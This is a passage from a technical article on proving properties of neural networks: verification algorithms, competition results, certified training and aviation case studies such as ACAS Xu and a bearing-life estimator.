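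The 0.6 in the second case is lower than necessary because it comes from the corner (0.55, 0.05), where x1 is larger than x2, so the corner lies outside that case. A verifier can tighten the bound by using the case's condition that x1 − x2 is negative. Adding any positive multiple β of x1 − x2 to the margin lowers the result. With β = 1, the sum is (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1, which is at least 1.1, so the margin is above 1.1 too. α,β-CROWN optimises this multiplier, the β in its name, together with the slopes.

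A real network has many undecided units, so the verifier may have to split repeatedly. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, set out the standard procedure:

1. Put the whole problem in a queue.
2. Take a case from the queue and compute a lower bound on its margin with a fast method, such as linear relaxation.
3. If the bound is positive, the case needs no more work.
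4. If it isn't, choose an undecided ReLU and add two new cases to the queue, one with the unit on and one with it off.
5. Repeat until the queue is empty, which proves the property, or until a case with every unit fixed still has a negative bound, which disproves it.

Interval bounds and linear relaxation are sound, but they leave some true properties unproved. Adding branch and bound can make a verifier complete for ReLU networks, meaning that it will always prove or disprove the property given enough time. The bounds become exact once no units are undecided, if the verifier takes each case's conditions into account. For example, at ε = 0.6, the case x1 − x2 ≥ 0 has an exact minimum of −0.2, and the inputs that reach it are real counterexamples.

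The time needed depends heavily on which unit the verifier splits first, because fixing an early unit can tighten the limits on many later ones. It also depends on how many cases the verifier must bound. Ren and colleagues studied α,β-CROWN on five image networks and found that the bound usually rises with every split. On four of the networks, it never fell along at least 97% of the search paths, but on the fifth the share was 72%. The bound can fall because α,β-CROWN chooses new slopes for each case.

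One method uses this pattern to skip cases. It fixes several units at once, checks whether the bound has become positive, and then searches back for the point where it first did. Over 500 queries, the method reduced average verification time by 17% to 30% compared with existing tools.

A verifier can also cut the input box into smaller boxes instead of splitting on a ReLU. In the toy example, plain interval bounds are enough if the verifier divides the range of x1 into ten equal slices. Each slice is 0.09 wide, and the bound in each is 0.1 − 0.09 = 0.01. The ReLU split needed only two cases, but slicing works with any kind of unit and suits networks with few inputs. With hundreds of inputs, the number of boxes quickly becomes unmanageable.

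The same procedure works for properties that cover a region of inputs. The rule from the first section requires the toy network to choose A whenever x1 is between 0 and 5 and x2 is between 0.1 and 5. Interval bounds give only m ≥ −4.8, which is too weak to prove the rule. Splitting on the sign of x1 − x2 gives m = 2·x2 ≥ 0.2 in one case and m = x1 + x2 ≥ 0.1 in the other, so m is positive and the rule holds throughout the region.

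On the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks in the 2026 competition, a simple attack found most of the counterexamples, but most of the proofs needed splitting. The set has 186 queries, of which 139 have a proof and 47 a counterexample. One entry, SuperSimple, deliberately leaves out splitting. It runs a PGD attack, then tries linear relaxation with optimised slopes. It found 38 of the 47 counterexamples but only 54 of the 139 proofs. Three tools that split the problem using branch and bound settled all 186 queries.

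### Handing the query to a solver

Another approach is to write the network and the query as constraints and pass them to a general-purpose solver. Urban and Miné group most verifiers for trained networks by whether they use satisfiability solving, optimisation, or abstract interpretation, of which interval bounds are an example.

Satisfiability solvers look for values that meet every constraint in a list, or show that no such values exist. Reluplex (Katz et al., 2017) extends the simplex method, an algorithm for linear constraints, to handle ReLUs. It first finds values that satisfy the linear constraints, ignoring the relation between each ReLU's input and output. Then it tries to adjust the values that violate this relation.

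For the toy network at ε = 0.45, the solver might first try the corner (0.55, 0.05), where h1 = 0.6. A counterexample needs h2 to be at least as large as h1, so the solver sets h2 to 0.6. But x1 − x2 is only 0.5 there, so the ReLU should return 0.5. If the solver lowers h2 to 0.5, label A wins and the point is no longer a counterexample. If it instead raises x1 to 0.65 so that x1 − x2 = 0.6, h1 rises to 0.7 and h2 is again 0.1 too small.

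When repairs to the same unit keep failing, Reluplex splits it into its on and off states. With the unit on, a counterexample requires x1 + x2 ≤ x1 − x2, so x2 must be zero or less, but x2 is at least 0.05. With the unit off, a counterexample requires x1 + x2 ≤ 0, but that sum is at least 0.6. Both cases are contradictory, so the query is unsatisfiable and the property holds. Reluplex can avoid splitting units that turn out not to matter because it splits a unit only after repairs have failed.

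Its successor, Marabou, accepts more kinds of units, tightens their limits by analysing the network as a whole, and can divide a query among several processors. NeuralSAT uses clause learning, a technique from satisfiability solvers. When a combination of on and off states leads to a contradiction, the solver finds which of those states caused it and records that they can't occur together. It then skips every case that includes all of them.

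Mixed-integer programming, the main optimisation approach, gives each undecided unit a switch a that must be 0 or 1. Four linear constraints then describe the ReLU exactly:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, and h ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

If a = 1, the second and fourth constraints force h to equal z. If a = 0, the first and third force h to be 0. The solver minimises the margin under these constraints, and the property holds if the minimum is positive.

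Solvers usually begin by letting a take any value between 0 and 1. For the toy network, this gives a bound of −0.1 at the corner (0.55, 0.05), with a = 0.5. This matches the earlier bound because, when a can vary freely, the constraints allow exactly the area below the upper line of the linear relaxation. The solver then fixes a at 1 and then at 0, which gives minimums of 0.1 and 1.1. The smaller of the two, 0.1, is the true minimum over the square.

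The limits l and u affect how tight the solver's first bound is. If they were set to −10 and 10, the four constraints would still be exact, but the first bound would be −4.65 instead of −0.1. This makes little difference for a single unit, but with hundreds of units, the solver can rule out few cases early if the bounds are weak. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN therefore first computes tight limits by bound propagation, then passes the problem to a mixed-integer solver.

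### Pushing whole sets through the network

Reachability methods compute the set of all outputs the network can produce from the input set, or a slightly larger set that contains those outputs. They then check whether the computed set includes a forbidden output.

A common shape for such a set is the zonotope, a centre point plus a number of terms that vary independently. The toy inputs become x1 = 1 + 0.45·e1 and x2 = 0.5 + 0.45·e2, where e1 and e2 each lie between −1 and 1. Weighted sums of zonotopes are exact. An undecided ReLU adds a new term, e3, which covers the gap between two parallel lines around the ReLU. For the toy network the result, with rounded numbers, is

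m = 0.96 + 0.10·e1 + 0.80·e2 − 0.16·e3.

The lowest value is −0.1, as with linear relaxation. The effects of x1 on the two units share the term e1, so they largely cancel, which does not happen with intervals. A zonotope verifier also has to split to finish the proof. PyRAT, developed at the French research institute CEA-List, splits on the inputs for small problems and on the ReLUs for larger networks.

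A star set also consists of a centre and varying terms, but linear constraints can restrict how the terms vary together, so it can represent one side of a split exactly. At an undecided ReLU, an exact star method splits the set in two and carries both parts forward. It can also return every failing input instead of just one. For the toy network at ε = 0.6, that would be the whole strip where x2 is zero or less. Seeing the full region makes it much easier for an engineer to judge whether a failure matters in practice.

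NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, first runs simulations to look for a counterexample, then tries rough star sets, then tighter ones. It runs the exact analysis last because that takes a lot of computation.

Reachability is particularly useful for controllers, because their outputs affect their next inputs and a single query about the network alone can't verify behavior over time. A tool can feed the set of possible commands into a model of the vehicle, compute the set of possible positions a moment later, and repeat. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, does this to check properties such as whether a car keeps a safe distance over a period of time.

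### Which methods work best?

The annual competition, VNN-COMP, began in 2020. The organisers didn't rank the tools that year, because the main aim was to agree on shared problems, according to SAIL (2020), a research group at Imperial College London. The group entered two verifiers, one based on mixed-integer programming and the other on bound propagation, and reports that both were among the best on several problem sets.

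The competition has since become much stricter. Networks come in a standard file format, ONNX, and properties in another, VNN-LIB. Each team chooses one of three equally priced types of cloud machine, some with a powerful graphics processor (GPU) and others with a larger number of ordinary processors (CPUs). The organisers run every tool themselves, with a time limit for each query.

A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, gets none for an undecided query, and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The organisers then rescale the points on each problem set so that the best tool gets 100, which makes a set of 12 queries count as much as one with 1,080.

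One wrong answer cancels fifteen correct ones, so a tool still gains points on average by guessing if its guesses are right more than fifteen times in sixteen. SobolBox works in roughly this way. It estimates the network's range of outputs from samples and reports a property as proved if that range contains no violation. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound. In 2026 it got full marks on two of the problem sets, but none of its reported proofs would be acceptable in a safety case.

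Rounding complicated the judging in 2025, when the organisers found counterexamples that broke a property on one machine but not on another. They published a second ranking that allowed a tiny tolerance, and the first four places were the same in both. Since 2026, a counterexample can overrule another tool's proof only if it breaks the property on a fixed reference set-up with no tolerance.

Kaulen and colleagues ranked seven tools in 2025. The 2026 edition took place at a symposium in Lisbon on 24–25 July, and Ladner and colleagues ranked thirteen. The table shows the scores of the six best tools of 2026 on the main group of problem sets, under the strict counterexample rule in 2025:

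| Tool | Main approach | 2025 (of 1,600) | 2026 (of 2,400) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | linear bounds, branch and bound | 1,566.9 | 2,344.0 |
| Vibecheck | a mixture of methods | not entered | 2,278.6 |
| PyRAT | zonotopes, branch and bound | 1,228.4 | 1,813.6 |
| NeuralSAT | clause learning with bounds | 1,430.2 | 1,725.5 |
| NNV | star sets | 796.4 | 1,149.5 |
| CORA | zonotopes | 987.2 | 1,055.5 |

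The totals aren't comparable because the number of problem sets rose from 16 to 24. α,β-CROWN's score stayed at about 98% of the maximum. In 2026 it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. NeuralSAT's score fell from 89% to 72% of the maximum, partly because penalties reduced it to zero on a problem set where the tool had settled 89% of the queries correctly.

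Vibecheck surprisingly came second in the 2026 results. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. It combines bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programming and a GPU-based branch and bound. The organisers counted none of its answers as wrong. Building a fast verifier used to take a research group years, so AI assistants could make such tools much easier to obtain. A safety engineer would still need grounds for trusting AI-written code.

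Kaulen and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the best tools were converging on linear bound propagation with branch and bound, run on GPUs, and Ladner and colleagues agreed a year later. The approach suits GPUs because the cases in the queue are largely independent, so the program can bound many of them at once. The progress is clear on ACAS Xu, where the original verification runs took from seconds to days and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 queries with a limit of 116 seconds per query, although their hardware was also newer.

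An engineer is unlikely to match these results at the first attempt. Participants propose most of the problems, vote on which sets count towards the main ranking, and can tune their tools for each set. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped propose seven of the 24 sets in 2026, though it came first outright on only three of them and tied for first on another. SuperSimple, built partly to estimate what a non-specialist could achieve with simple techniques and modest hardware, scored 665.3, or 28% of the maximum.

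The leading verification tool, α,β-CROWN, is becoming easier to access. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* shows how to run it on the collision-avoidance properties from within MATLAB, which many control engineers already use.

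## Can a network be trained so that its robustness can be proved?

An adversarially trained network can withstand every attack tried against it even though a verifier cannot prove it robust. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) compared training methods for image classifiers under comparable conditions. With ε at 2/255, their PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network classified 72.4% of test images correctly under AutoAttack. They then gave a verifier 1,000 seconds for each of the first ten images, and it could not prove the network robust on any of them. The result was the same for all ten of their adversarially trained networks, across three data sets. Ten images are too few to estimate a rate for one network, but the lack of a single proof in 100 attempts shows a clear pattern.

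The verifier ran out of time on these images, largely because too many ReLUs were undecided, and each of those can double the number of cases to check. It did not find the images vulnerable. Mao and colleagues estimated the share of undecided ReLUs by adding random noise to digit images and counting the units that switched on or off. The share was much lower with adversarial training than with ordinary training. At ε = 0.1, training on interval bounds lowered it to about a third of the share with EDAC, a recent form of adversarial training.

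The bounds are also loose, and nothing in adversarial training tightens them. Compare the toy network, at the input (1, 0.5) with ε = 0.45, with a rival that ignores x1:

h1 = ReLU(2·x2)

h2 = ReLU(−2·x2)

| | Lowest margin in the square | Interval bound on the margin | Loss at the worst point | Loss from the interval bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy network | 0.1 | −0.8 | 0.64 | 1.17 |
| Rival | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

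The two networks are equally robust, so adversarial training favours neither. But intervals alone can prove the rival network robust, whereas the proof for the toy network needs a better method and a split. An engineer who wants a proof should therefore train on the values in the last column.

### Training on the bound

Certified training produces networks whose robustness can be proved. During training, it computes a proved lower bound on the margin and uses that bound in the loss instead of the margin that an attack found. The resulting loss is an upper bound on the true worst-case loss.

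Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, showed that simple interval bounds were enough to beat more sophisticated methods. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, set out the calculation, which goes as follows for each training input:

1. Describe the perturbation set by its centre c, which is the input itself, and its radius r, which is ε for every value.
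2. At each layer of weighted sums, compute the new centre W·c + b and the new radius |W|·r. Here W holds the layer's weights, b its biases, and |W| the same weights without their signs.
3. At each ReLU, pass the two ends of the range, c − r and c + r, through the unit, and turn the results back into a centre and a radius.
4. At the output, subtract the highest possible score of each wrong label from the lowest possible score of the correct one.
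5. Compute the loss from these worst-case margins, and update the weights to lower it.

For the toy network, step 4 gives a bound of −0.8, as before. Suppose each update changes every weight by 0.1 times the rate at which the bound increases with that weight. The first update takes the weights of h1 from (1, 1) to (1.055, 1.005) and those of h2 from (1, −1) to (0.855, −1.005), and the bound rises to −0.56. After four updates the weights are (1.22, 1.02) and (0.42, −1.02), and the bound is 0.16. Because the bound is now positive, intervals alone are enough to prove the network robust.

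The biggest change is to the weight of x1 in h2. The original bound was loose because it let x1 be low in one unit and high in the other, and a smaller weight reduces the resulting error. The true lowest margin has also risen, from 0.1 to 0.54, and the gap between it and the bound has shrunk from 0.9 to 0.38. Gowal and colleagues observed that in large networks too, interval bounds can be quite weak in general, but with the right loss and training schedule, the network adapts until they are tight.

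### Why ε has to grow slowly

The schedule matters because interval bounds on an untrained deep network are useless. In a layer whose units each sum 100 values with random weights of 0.1 or −0.1, the positive and negative terms largely cancel, so the sums are about as large as the inputs. The interval's radius is computed with the absolute values of the weights, so nothing cancels and it grows tenfold. Ignoring the ReLUs, seven such layers multiply the radius by ten million.

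Gowal and colleagues therefore started with ε at zero and raised it to its final value over hundreds of passes through the training data. Over the same period they shifted the loss from ordinary to certified:

κ × (loss on the clean input) + (1 − κ) × (loss from the interval bound),

with κ falling from 1 to 0. Later work shortened the schedule by starting from smaller random weights and penalising bounds that grow too fast. It also raises ε exponentially during the first quarter of the ramp and linearly after that, which keeps ε small while the network is still learning the task.

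Many later researchers dropped the gradual shift in κ as unnecessary. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos restored it and searched for the best settings automatically. They found that more time on the clean loss produced better networks, and that the older methods had looked worse than they were because nobody had tuned them properly.

### Why looser bounds can train better networks

Training with tighter relaxations, such as linear relaxation, has usually produced worse networks than training with intervals, even though the bounds are tighter. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports that Jovanović and colleagues traced this to the training loss, which tighter relaxations make discontinuous and harder to minimise.

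A jump can arise in a single undecided ReLU. Linear relaxation needs a slope α for the lower line, and a simple rule sets it to 1 if the upper limit u is further from zero than the lower limit l, and to 0 otherwise. Suppose l = −1 and a weight update moves u from 0.99 to 1.01. The slope changes from 0 to 1, and the lowest point of the line drops from 0 to −1. Training takes small steps along a gradient, and the gradient does not reflect such a jump. The interval lower bound for the same unit stays at 0. Interval bounds are cruder, but they always change smoothly enough for small steps to work.

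Interval training also pushes a network towards weights that make its interval bounds tight. Mao and colleagues measure this with propagation tightness. They replace the network with a linear one near the input, then divide the radius of the smallest possible output range by the radius that intervals give. For the toy network the ratio is 0.5. The four updates above raise it to 1, because they switch the second unit off at the input. The rival's ratio is also 1. Networks trained on tighter relaxations don't adapt to their bounds in this way.

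The paradox has exceptions. CROWN-IBP uses intervals inside the network and linear relaxation only for the final scores, and in the tests by Mao and colleagues it had higher certified accuracy than plain intervals in three of five settings. After the retuning by Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, it certified 60.9% of CIFAR-10 images at ε = 2/255, compared with 56.0% for intervals, and was also more accurate on clean images. At ε = 8/255, intervals were still about one percentage point ahead. Slightly tighter bounds can evidently help if they don't make the loss too erratic.

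### Mixing attacks with bounds

Forcing a network to suit interval bounds limits what it can learn. On both digits and CIFAR-10, Mao and colleagues found that at small ε, the networks with the highest certified accuracy had the lowest propagation tightness. At large ε there was no such clear relation. Several methods therefore weaken the interval loss by combining it with an attack:

- SABR first runs PGD to find a harmful input, then computes interval bounds only for a small box around it, inside the full perturbation set.
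- TAPS splits the network in two. It uses intervals for the first part and PGD for the second, so that an estimate that is too pessimistic and one that is too optimistic partly cancel.
- STAPS applies TAPS to SABR's small box.
- MTL-IBP computes both losses in full and minimises (1 − α) × (PGD loss) + α × (interval loss). This α is a weight and has nothing to do with the slope of a relaxed ReLU.

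On the original toy network, a SABR box with a fifth of the full radius, placed against the bottom edge of the square, gives a bound of −0.08 instead of −0.8. The true minimum is 0.1, so the smaller box gives a much better estimate of the worst case. But it covers only part of the square, so a network could score well on it and still fail elsewhere.

None of these losses is a proved upper limit, so a low training loss doesn't prove that the network is robust. This is acceptable as long as a sound verifier checks the finished network. Training only has to produce one that the verifier can handle, and most of these tests use branch and bound for the final check.

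The newest method, AD-CERT, from Melis and colleagues, replaces the PGD half of MTL-IBP and keeps the interval loss unchanged. They first train a network with PGD, then use it as the teacher for a second network of the same design. The second network learns to give an attacked input the same probabilities that the teacher gives the clean one. These probabilities set a finite target for the margin, whereas with ordinary labels the loss keeps falling however large the margin grows.

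Melis and colleagues tried eight weights for the interval loss, from 0.0005 to 0.05, on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. Lowering the weight raised clean accuracy and accuracy under attack across the whole range. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then fell steeply once the weight was too small to keep the bounds tight.

### What a provable network costs

The table shows results on CIFAR-10 for a single design, a convolutional network with seven layers. The AD-CERT figures come from Melis and colleagues and the rest from Mao and colleagues. Each cell gives accuracy on clean images, then under attack, then certified accuracy:

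| Training | ε = 2/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.3% clean | 91.3% clean |
| PGD | 88.7 / 72.4 / about 0 | 78.7 / 35.9 / about 0 |
| EDAC | 89.2 / 72.4 / about 0 | 79.0 / 42.5 / about 0 |
| Intervals | 67.5 / 56.1 / 56.0 | 48.5 / 35.5 / 35.3 |
| SABR | 77.9 / 65.6 / 63.6 | 52.7 / 36.1 / 35.3 |
| STAPS | 77.1 / 66.1 / 64.2 | 51.5 / 35.5 / 35.1 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8 / 67.7 / 64.4 | 54.3 / 36.0 / 35.4 |
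| AD-CERT | 79.2 / 68.4 / 65.1 | 53.7 / 36.7 / 35.8 |

A network's true robust accuracy lies between its last two figures. For the interval network at 2/255, those figures are a tenth of a percentage point apart. For the PGD network, the true value could be anywhere from nearly zero to 72.4%. The PGD network may well be more robust, since AutoAttack is a reliable test, but nobody can currently prove it.

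At 2/255, AD-CERT's clean accuracy is 12 points lower than ordinary training's and 9 points lower than PGD's. At 8/255, it is 38 points lower than ordinary training's. The resulting network misclassifies almost half of all unaltered photographs, which is too many for a safety-critical system, regardless of what can be proved about its robustness.

Certified training loses far less accuracy on handwritten digits. Ordinary training classifies 99.50% of clean digits correctly. AD-CERT reaches 99.25%, with 98.53% certified, at ε = 0.1, and 98.85%, with 93.98% certified, at ε = 0.3. The drop in clean accuracy at ε = 0.3 is only 0.65 percentage points, but it more than doubles the number of errors.

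Better tuning somewhat reduces the accuracy lost in making robustness provable. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos ran 300 trials for each method and setting, looking for a range of the best trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy. At 2/255 they found a SABR network with 82.0% clean and 64.1% certified accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet their best MTL-IBP networks reached about 30.7% certified accuracy, more than the 28.2% that Melis and colleagues reported for AD-CERT, at almost the same clean accuracy. AD-CERT's lead over older methods therefore depends partly on how thoroughly those methods were tuned.

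At 8/255, tuning made little difference. Plain intervals reached 35.4% certified accuracy, within half a point of AD-CERT, so years of new training methods have added almost nothing at that ε. SortNet does better. It doesn't use ReLUs, and its design prevents the output from changing faster than the input. Melis and colleagues list it at 54.8% clean accuracy and 40.4% certified accuracy, and the certified figure is higher than that of every ReLU network in the table. At 2/255, however, it is well behind, with 56.9% certified.

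All these figures are probably too high. Researchers in this field commonly choose training settings by looking at results on the test set, and Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos did the same to keep their figures comparable. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 search with a separate validation set, every method did worse on the test images at 2/255. The proofs are still valid, but an engineer should expect fewer of them on new data.

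Changing the training method also doesn't help with the hardest inputs. Mao and colleagues checked networks from six certified training methods on 10,000 test digits at ε = 0.3. They found that 452 digits had no robustness proof for any of the networks, while 9,180 had one for all six. If the networks had failed independently, nearly every digit would have had a proof for at least one of them. Some inputs seem intrinsically difficult, perhaps because they are close to a digit with another label.

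The loss of accuracy applies to images that resemble the training data. Certified training often did better than ordinary training on digits with 15 kinds of corruption absent from the training data, such as stripes and brightness changes. Both certified and adversarial training failed on brightness changes. An engineer who expects a particular kind of sensor fault would have to test for it separately.

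### One architecture, three kinds of training

The CORA problem set in the annual verification competition tests whether such training makes verification quick. Its proposers, who also develop the CORA verifier, trained one architecture with seven layers of 250 ReLUs on digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10. They used ordinary training, interval training, and set-based training, which pushes zonotopes through the network instead of intervals. Verifiers had a short time to determine whether any image in a given set would get the wrong label.

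In the 2025 results reported by Kaulen and colleagues, the best tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 153 of the 180 queries, with 22 proofs and 131 counterexamples. The other five tools with a score each found 19 to 21 proofs. Even nnenum, which found only four counterexamples, found 19 proofs. Where a proof was possible, it seems to have been easy to find, as the proposers had hoped it would be after training with bounds.

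The totals combine the three kinds of training, so they can't show which kind made the proofs possible. But failures weren't confined to ordinary networks. If each kind of training supplied a third of the queries, ordinary networks accounted for at most 60 of the 131 counterexamples, and at least 71 came from networks trained with interval or set-based methods. A training method can make a query easier to settle, but the result may still be a counterexample.

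### When the price is small

The digit results suggest why training for provable robustness can lose little accuracy. A digit image has a fairly large number of inputs, 784, but its strokes contrast so strongly with the background that a change of 0.1 in brightness hardly obscures them. The linear classifier with one strong feature, in the section on adversarial training, kept most of its margin under attack for the same reason.

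Training a controller with five or six physical inputs for the worst case often removes little useful evidence, for example when its sensors are accurate to within a metre and its decision depends on distances of hundreds of metres. Near the point where the right decision changes, though, even a small ε forces a choice between accuracy and robustness. The size of ε relative to the evidence the decision depends on therefore seems to matter at least as much as the number of inputs.

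A small network may not need certified training. The safeNLP problem set contains two sentence classifiers, each with 30 inputs and a single hidden layer of 128 ReLUs. One screens questions for a medical chatbot, and the other recognises people asking whether they are talking to a machine. Their developers trained them with PGD, adapted to boxes that contain reworded versions of each sentence. In 2025, α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 queries within a limit of 20 seconds each. So adversarial training prevents verification only when the network is large enough that the verifier has too many cases to check.

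The verifier decided every query, but 647 of those 1,080 answers were counterexamples, so most of the rules were false. For a network of this size, it makes sense to start with ordinary or PGD training and run the verifier. If it finds counterexamples, the engineer can train against stronger attacks or reconsider ε. If it runs out of time, adding a small interval term to the loss and gradually raising its weight loses only as much accuracy as the proof requires.

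## What has been proved about small networks built for critical tasks?

The small networks that researchers have verified most thoroughly take a few physical quantities as input and return advice or a command. Each quantity, such as a distance, a speed or a drug concentration, has a minimum and a maximum, so the possible inputs form a box that a verifier can cover. Experts on the task can also write rules about these quantities, which they can't do for pixels.

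Cofer (2023), who works for the aircraft equipment maker Collins Aerospace, set a similar limit in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*. He thought that simple networks could qualify for even the most critical aircraft functions if their inputs were a few sensor readings with fixed limits, rather than images. Onboard computers also have little memory, which gives engineers another reason to keep these networks small. Because a wrong output can kill people, one proof can be worth days of computing.

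### Ten rules for collision avoidance

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its designers modelled encounters between two aircraft, computed a score for every piece of advice in every situation, and stored the scores in a table. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) put the raw output of such calculations at hundreds of gigabytes. Even a horizontal table reduced by a factor of about 180 takes more than 2 GB, while the latest versions of one flight management computer have 512 MB of memory.

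Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time left until the aircraft are at the same height. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles, and the speeds of both aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left and right, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

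Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks when they introduced the Reluplex solver in 2017. The first says that if the intruder is far away and much slower than the drone, the network should not rate "clear of conflict" badly. In numbers:

if distance ≥ 55,948 feet, own speed ≥ 1,145 feet per second, and intruder speed ≤ 60 feet per second,

then the score for "clear of conflict" ≤ 1,500.

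The two angles can take any value. Reluplex proved this property for 41 of the 45 networks in about 110 hours total and timed out on the other four.

The second property covers the same situations and requires that "clear of conflict" never have the worst score of the five. Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 of the 36 networks tested. In these cases the intruder is about 17 km away and nearly standing still, so the likely result is only a needless turn. The eighth property was also false for the one network it applied to, and Reluplex took about 11 hours to find the counterexample.

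The first four properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, so the annual competition has 186 queries. Kaulen and colleagues report that, in the 2025 edition, the time limits in one problem set may not total more than six hours, which limits each query to 116 seconds. The best tools now settle every query within that limit.

The original questions about ACAS Xu have now been answered, but they were narrow. The networks accept distances up to 60,760 feet, own speeds from 100 to 1,200 feet per second and intruder speeds up to 1,200. The first property covers about one five-thousandth of this input space. Even there, it limits only one score, so a network can satisfy it and still give the wrong advice.

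These networks were early prototypes and have since been used mainly as a benchmark. Their developers trained them to copy the table, without adversarial training.

Cofer reports a similar check on a different network, a collision-avoidance algorithm from Boeing. He and two colleagues used the verifier Marabou to confirm that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder less than 2,750 metres away and flying in the same direction. They also found that the aircraft did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance, which was unintended. The second result is probably more useful, because the developers learned of the fault while they could still retrain the network.

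### Agreement with the whole table

Unlike most tasks, ACAS Xu has lookup tables that store an answer for every situation on a grid, which makes a much stronger requirement possible. The MLEAP consortium's *MLEAP Final Report* (2024), from a project for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), sets the aim of a model that fits these tables completely.

A network small enough to be useful will usually get some of the table's entries wrong. A Safety Net stores these exceptions. Engineers train a network on the table, find every input where its advice differs from the table's, and put those inputs and the correct advice in a second table. In flight, the system checks the second table first and runs the network only if the input isn't there. The second table can be smaller if the network is more accurate, but even a poor network is safe if the table is large enough.

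Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier team that used verifiers to find the exceptions. The team divided the inputs into 304,000 boxes and checked whether the network could give advice inconsistent with the table in each box. They first ran a fast bound-propagation tool, then used Reluplex and another solver on the boxes it left undecided. Any box without a proof went into the small table. The network and the table agreed on about 95% of cases, and the exceptions took up at most 162 kB. To keep the task manageable, the team fixed both speeds and considered only one value of the time input.

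Instead of using proofs, Christensen and colleagues ran the network on every grid point and stored each error. They did this for HCAS and VCAS, open-source systems for horizontal and vertical collision avoidance modelled on early ACAS X prototypes. The best networks had three to five hidden layers of about 50 to 100 units and reproduced at least 97% of the data. Together, the network and stored errors were almost a thousand times smaller than the original table for HCAS and more than ten times smaller for VCAS.

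The sweep is simpler than verification and covers more of the task, but its guarantee holds only at the grid points, and the network could give any advice between them. The older method covered the space between points because each proof applied to a whole box. One solution would be to round every sensor reading to the nearest grid point before it reaches the network. This would restrict the network to inputs checked in the sweep, but it would add a small error to each reading. Cofer lists this kind of rounding among the methods for simple systems.

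The approach doesn't need adversarial training because it stores the inputs the network gets wrong in a table instead of adding them back to the training data. It is still a proof of concept. In HCAS both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second, and the full ACAS specifications have up to 10,000 times as many states as these tables. A complete sweep also requires that the right answers have already been computed, which is true of few tasks.

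### How long will this bearing last?

ForMuLA (Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance), a joint project of EASA and Collins Aerospace, applied verification to a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing in airborne equipment will last. The project's report came out in April 2023. According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, maintenance staff use the output on the ground, so a wrong estimate has less immediate consequences than a wrong turn in flight.

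The network reads a window of successive measurements, so it has far more inputs than ACAS Xu. It returns a number instead of a label, which means that there is no margin to bound. A robustness property for such a network limits how far the estimate can move:

|f(x) − f(x₀)| ≤ δ for every x in which no value differs from x₀ by more than ε.

Here f(x₀) is the estimate for a recorded window x₀, and δ is the largest change in that estimate the engineer will accept. The verifier searches for an input whose estimate is more than δ above f(x₀), then for one whose estimate is more than δ below it.

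Cofer calls this property stability, while verification researchers usually call it local robustness. Cofer uses "robustness" for behaviour near the edge of the conditions that the system was designed for.

The second kind of property is monotonicity, which here means that the estimated life must not go up when the measurements show more wear. Although this is a natural rule for an engineer to write, it is awkward to verify because it compares two unknown inputs. A verifier has to search over both, which in effect means putting two copies of the network in one query.

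In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023) replaced each such rule, which covers the whole input space, with a set of local properties defined at the points of the test data. Once one window is fixed, its estimate is a known number, so the verifier only has to search for a more worn window with a higher estimate. They combined abstract interpretation with simulations that search for counterexamples.

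The competition's version of the problem includes a third kind of requirement, the if–then rule. When the measurements lie in given ranges, the estimate must also lie in a given range, whether or not anyone has recorded such a window of measurements.

Kirov and colleagues concluded that their numerical results confirm the method's applicability, which is reasonable for windows near those in the test set. Extending that conclusion to every window the network might receive depends on how well the test data represents real bearings, and they left analytical bounds on this approximation to future work. An engineer who reads that the estimator is "verified as monotonic" should therefore ask how many points were checked.

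EASA concluded that formal methods can help assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour for several of its certification objectives. It also said that the tools need to scale better and apply more widely, especially for models with many inputs. ForMuLA was a demonstration on an industrial design, and EASA's summary does not mention adversarial training.

The project has nevertheless had some influence. Ducoffe and Povéda (2024) cite it as an example of formal methods used to show compliance with aviation requirements. *Certification of avionic software based on machine learning* (2024) identifies monotonicity as a case where future regulations may make formal verification mandatory. This choice makes sense to me in engineering practice, because an expert only has to specify the direction in which the output should change, not its exact value.

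### When the output changes the next input

Both aircraft examples so far concern a single output from the network. A controller's outputs affect its next inputs, so a series of commands that are each acceptable can still lead to a crash.

The reachability tools described earlier follow this loop round by round. The sets they compute are slightly too large, and because each round starts from the previous round's set, the excess can build up.

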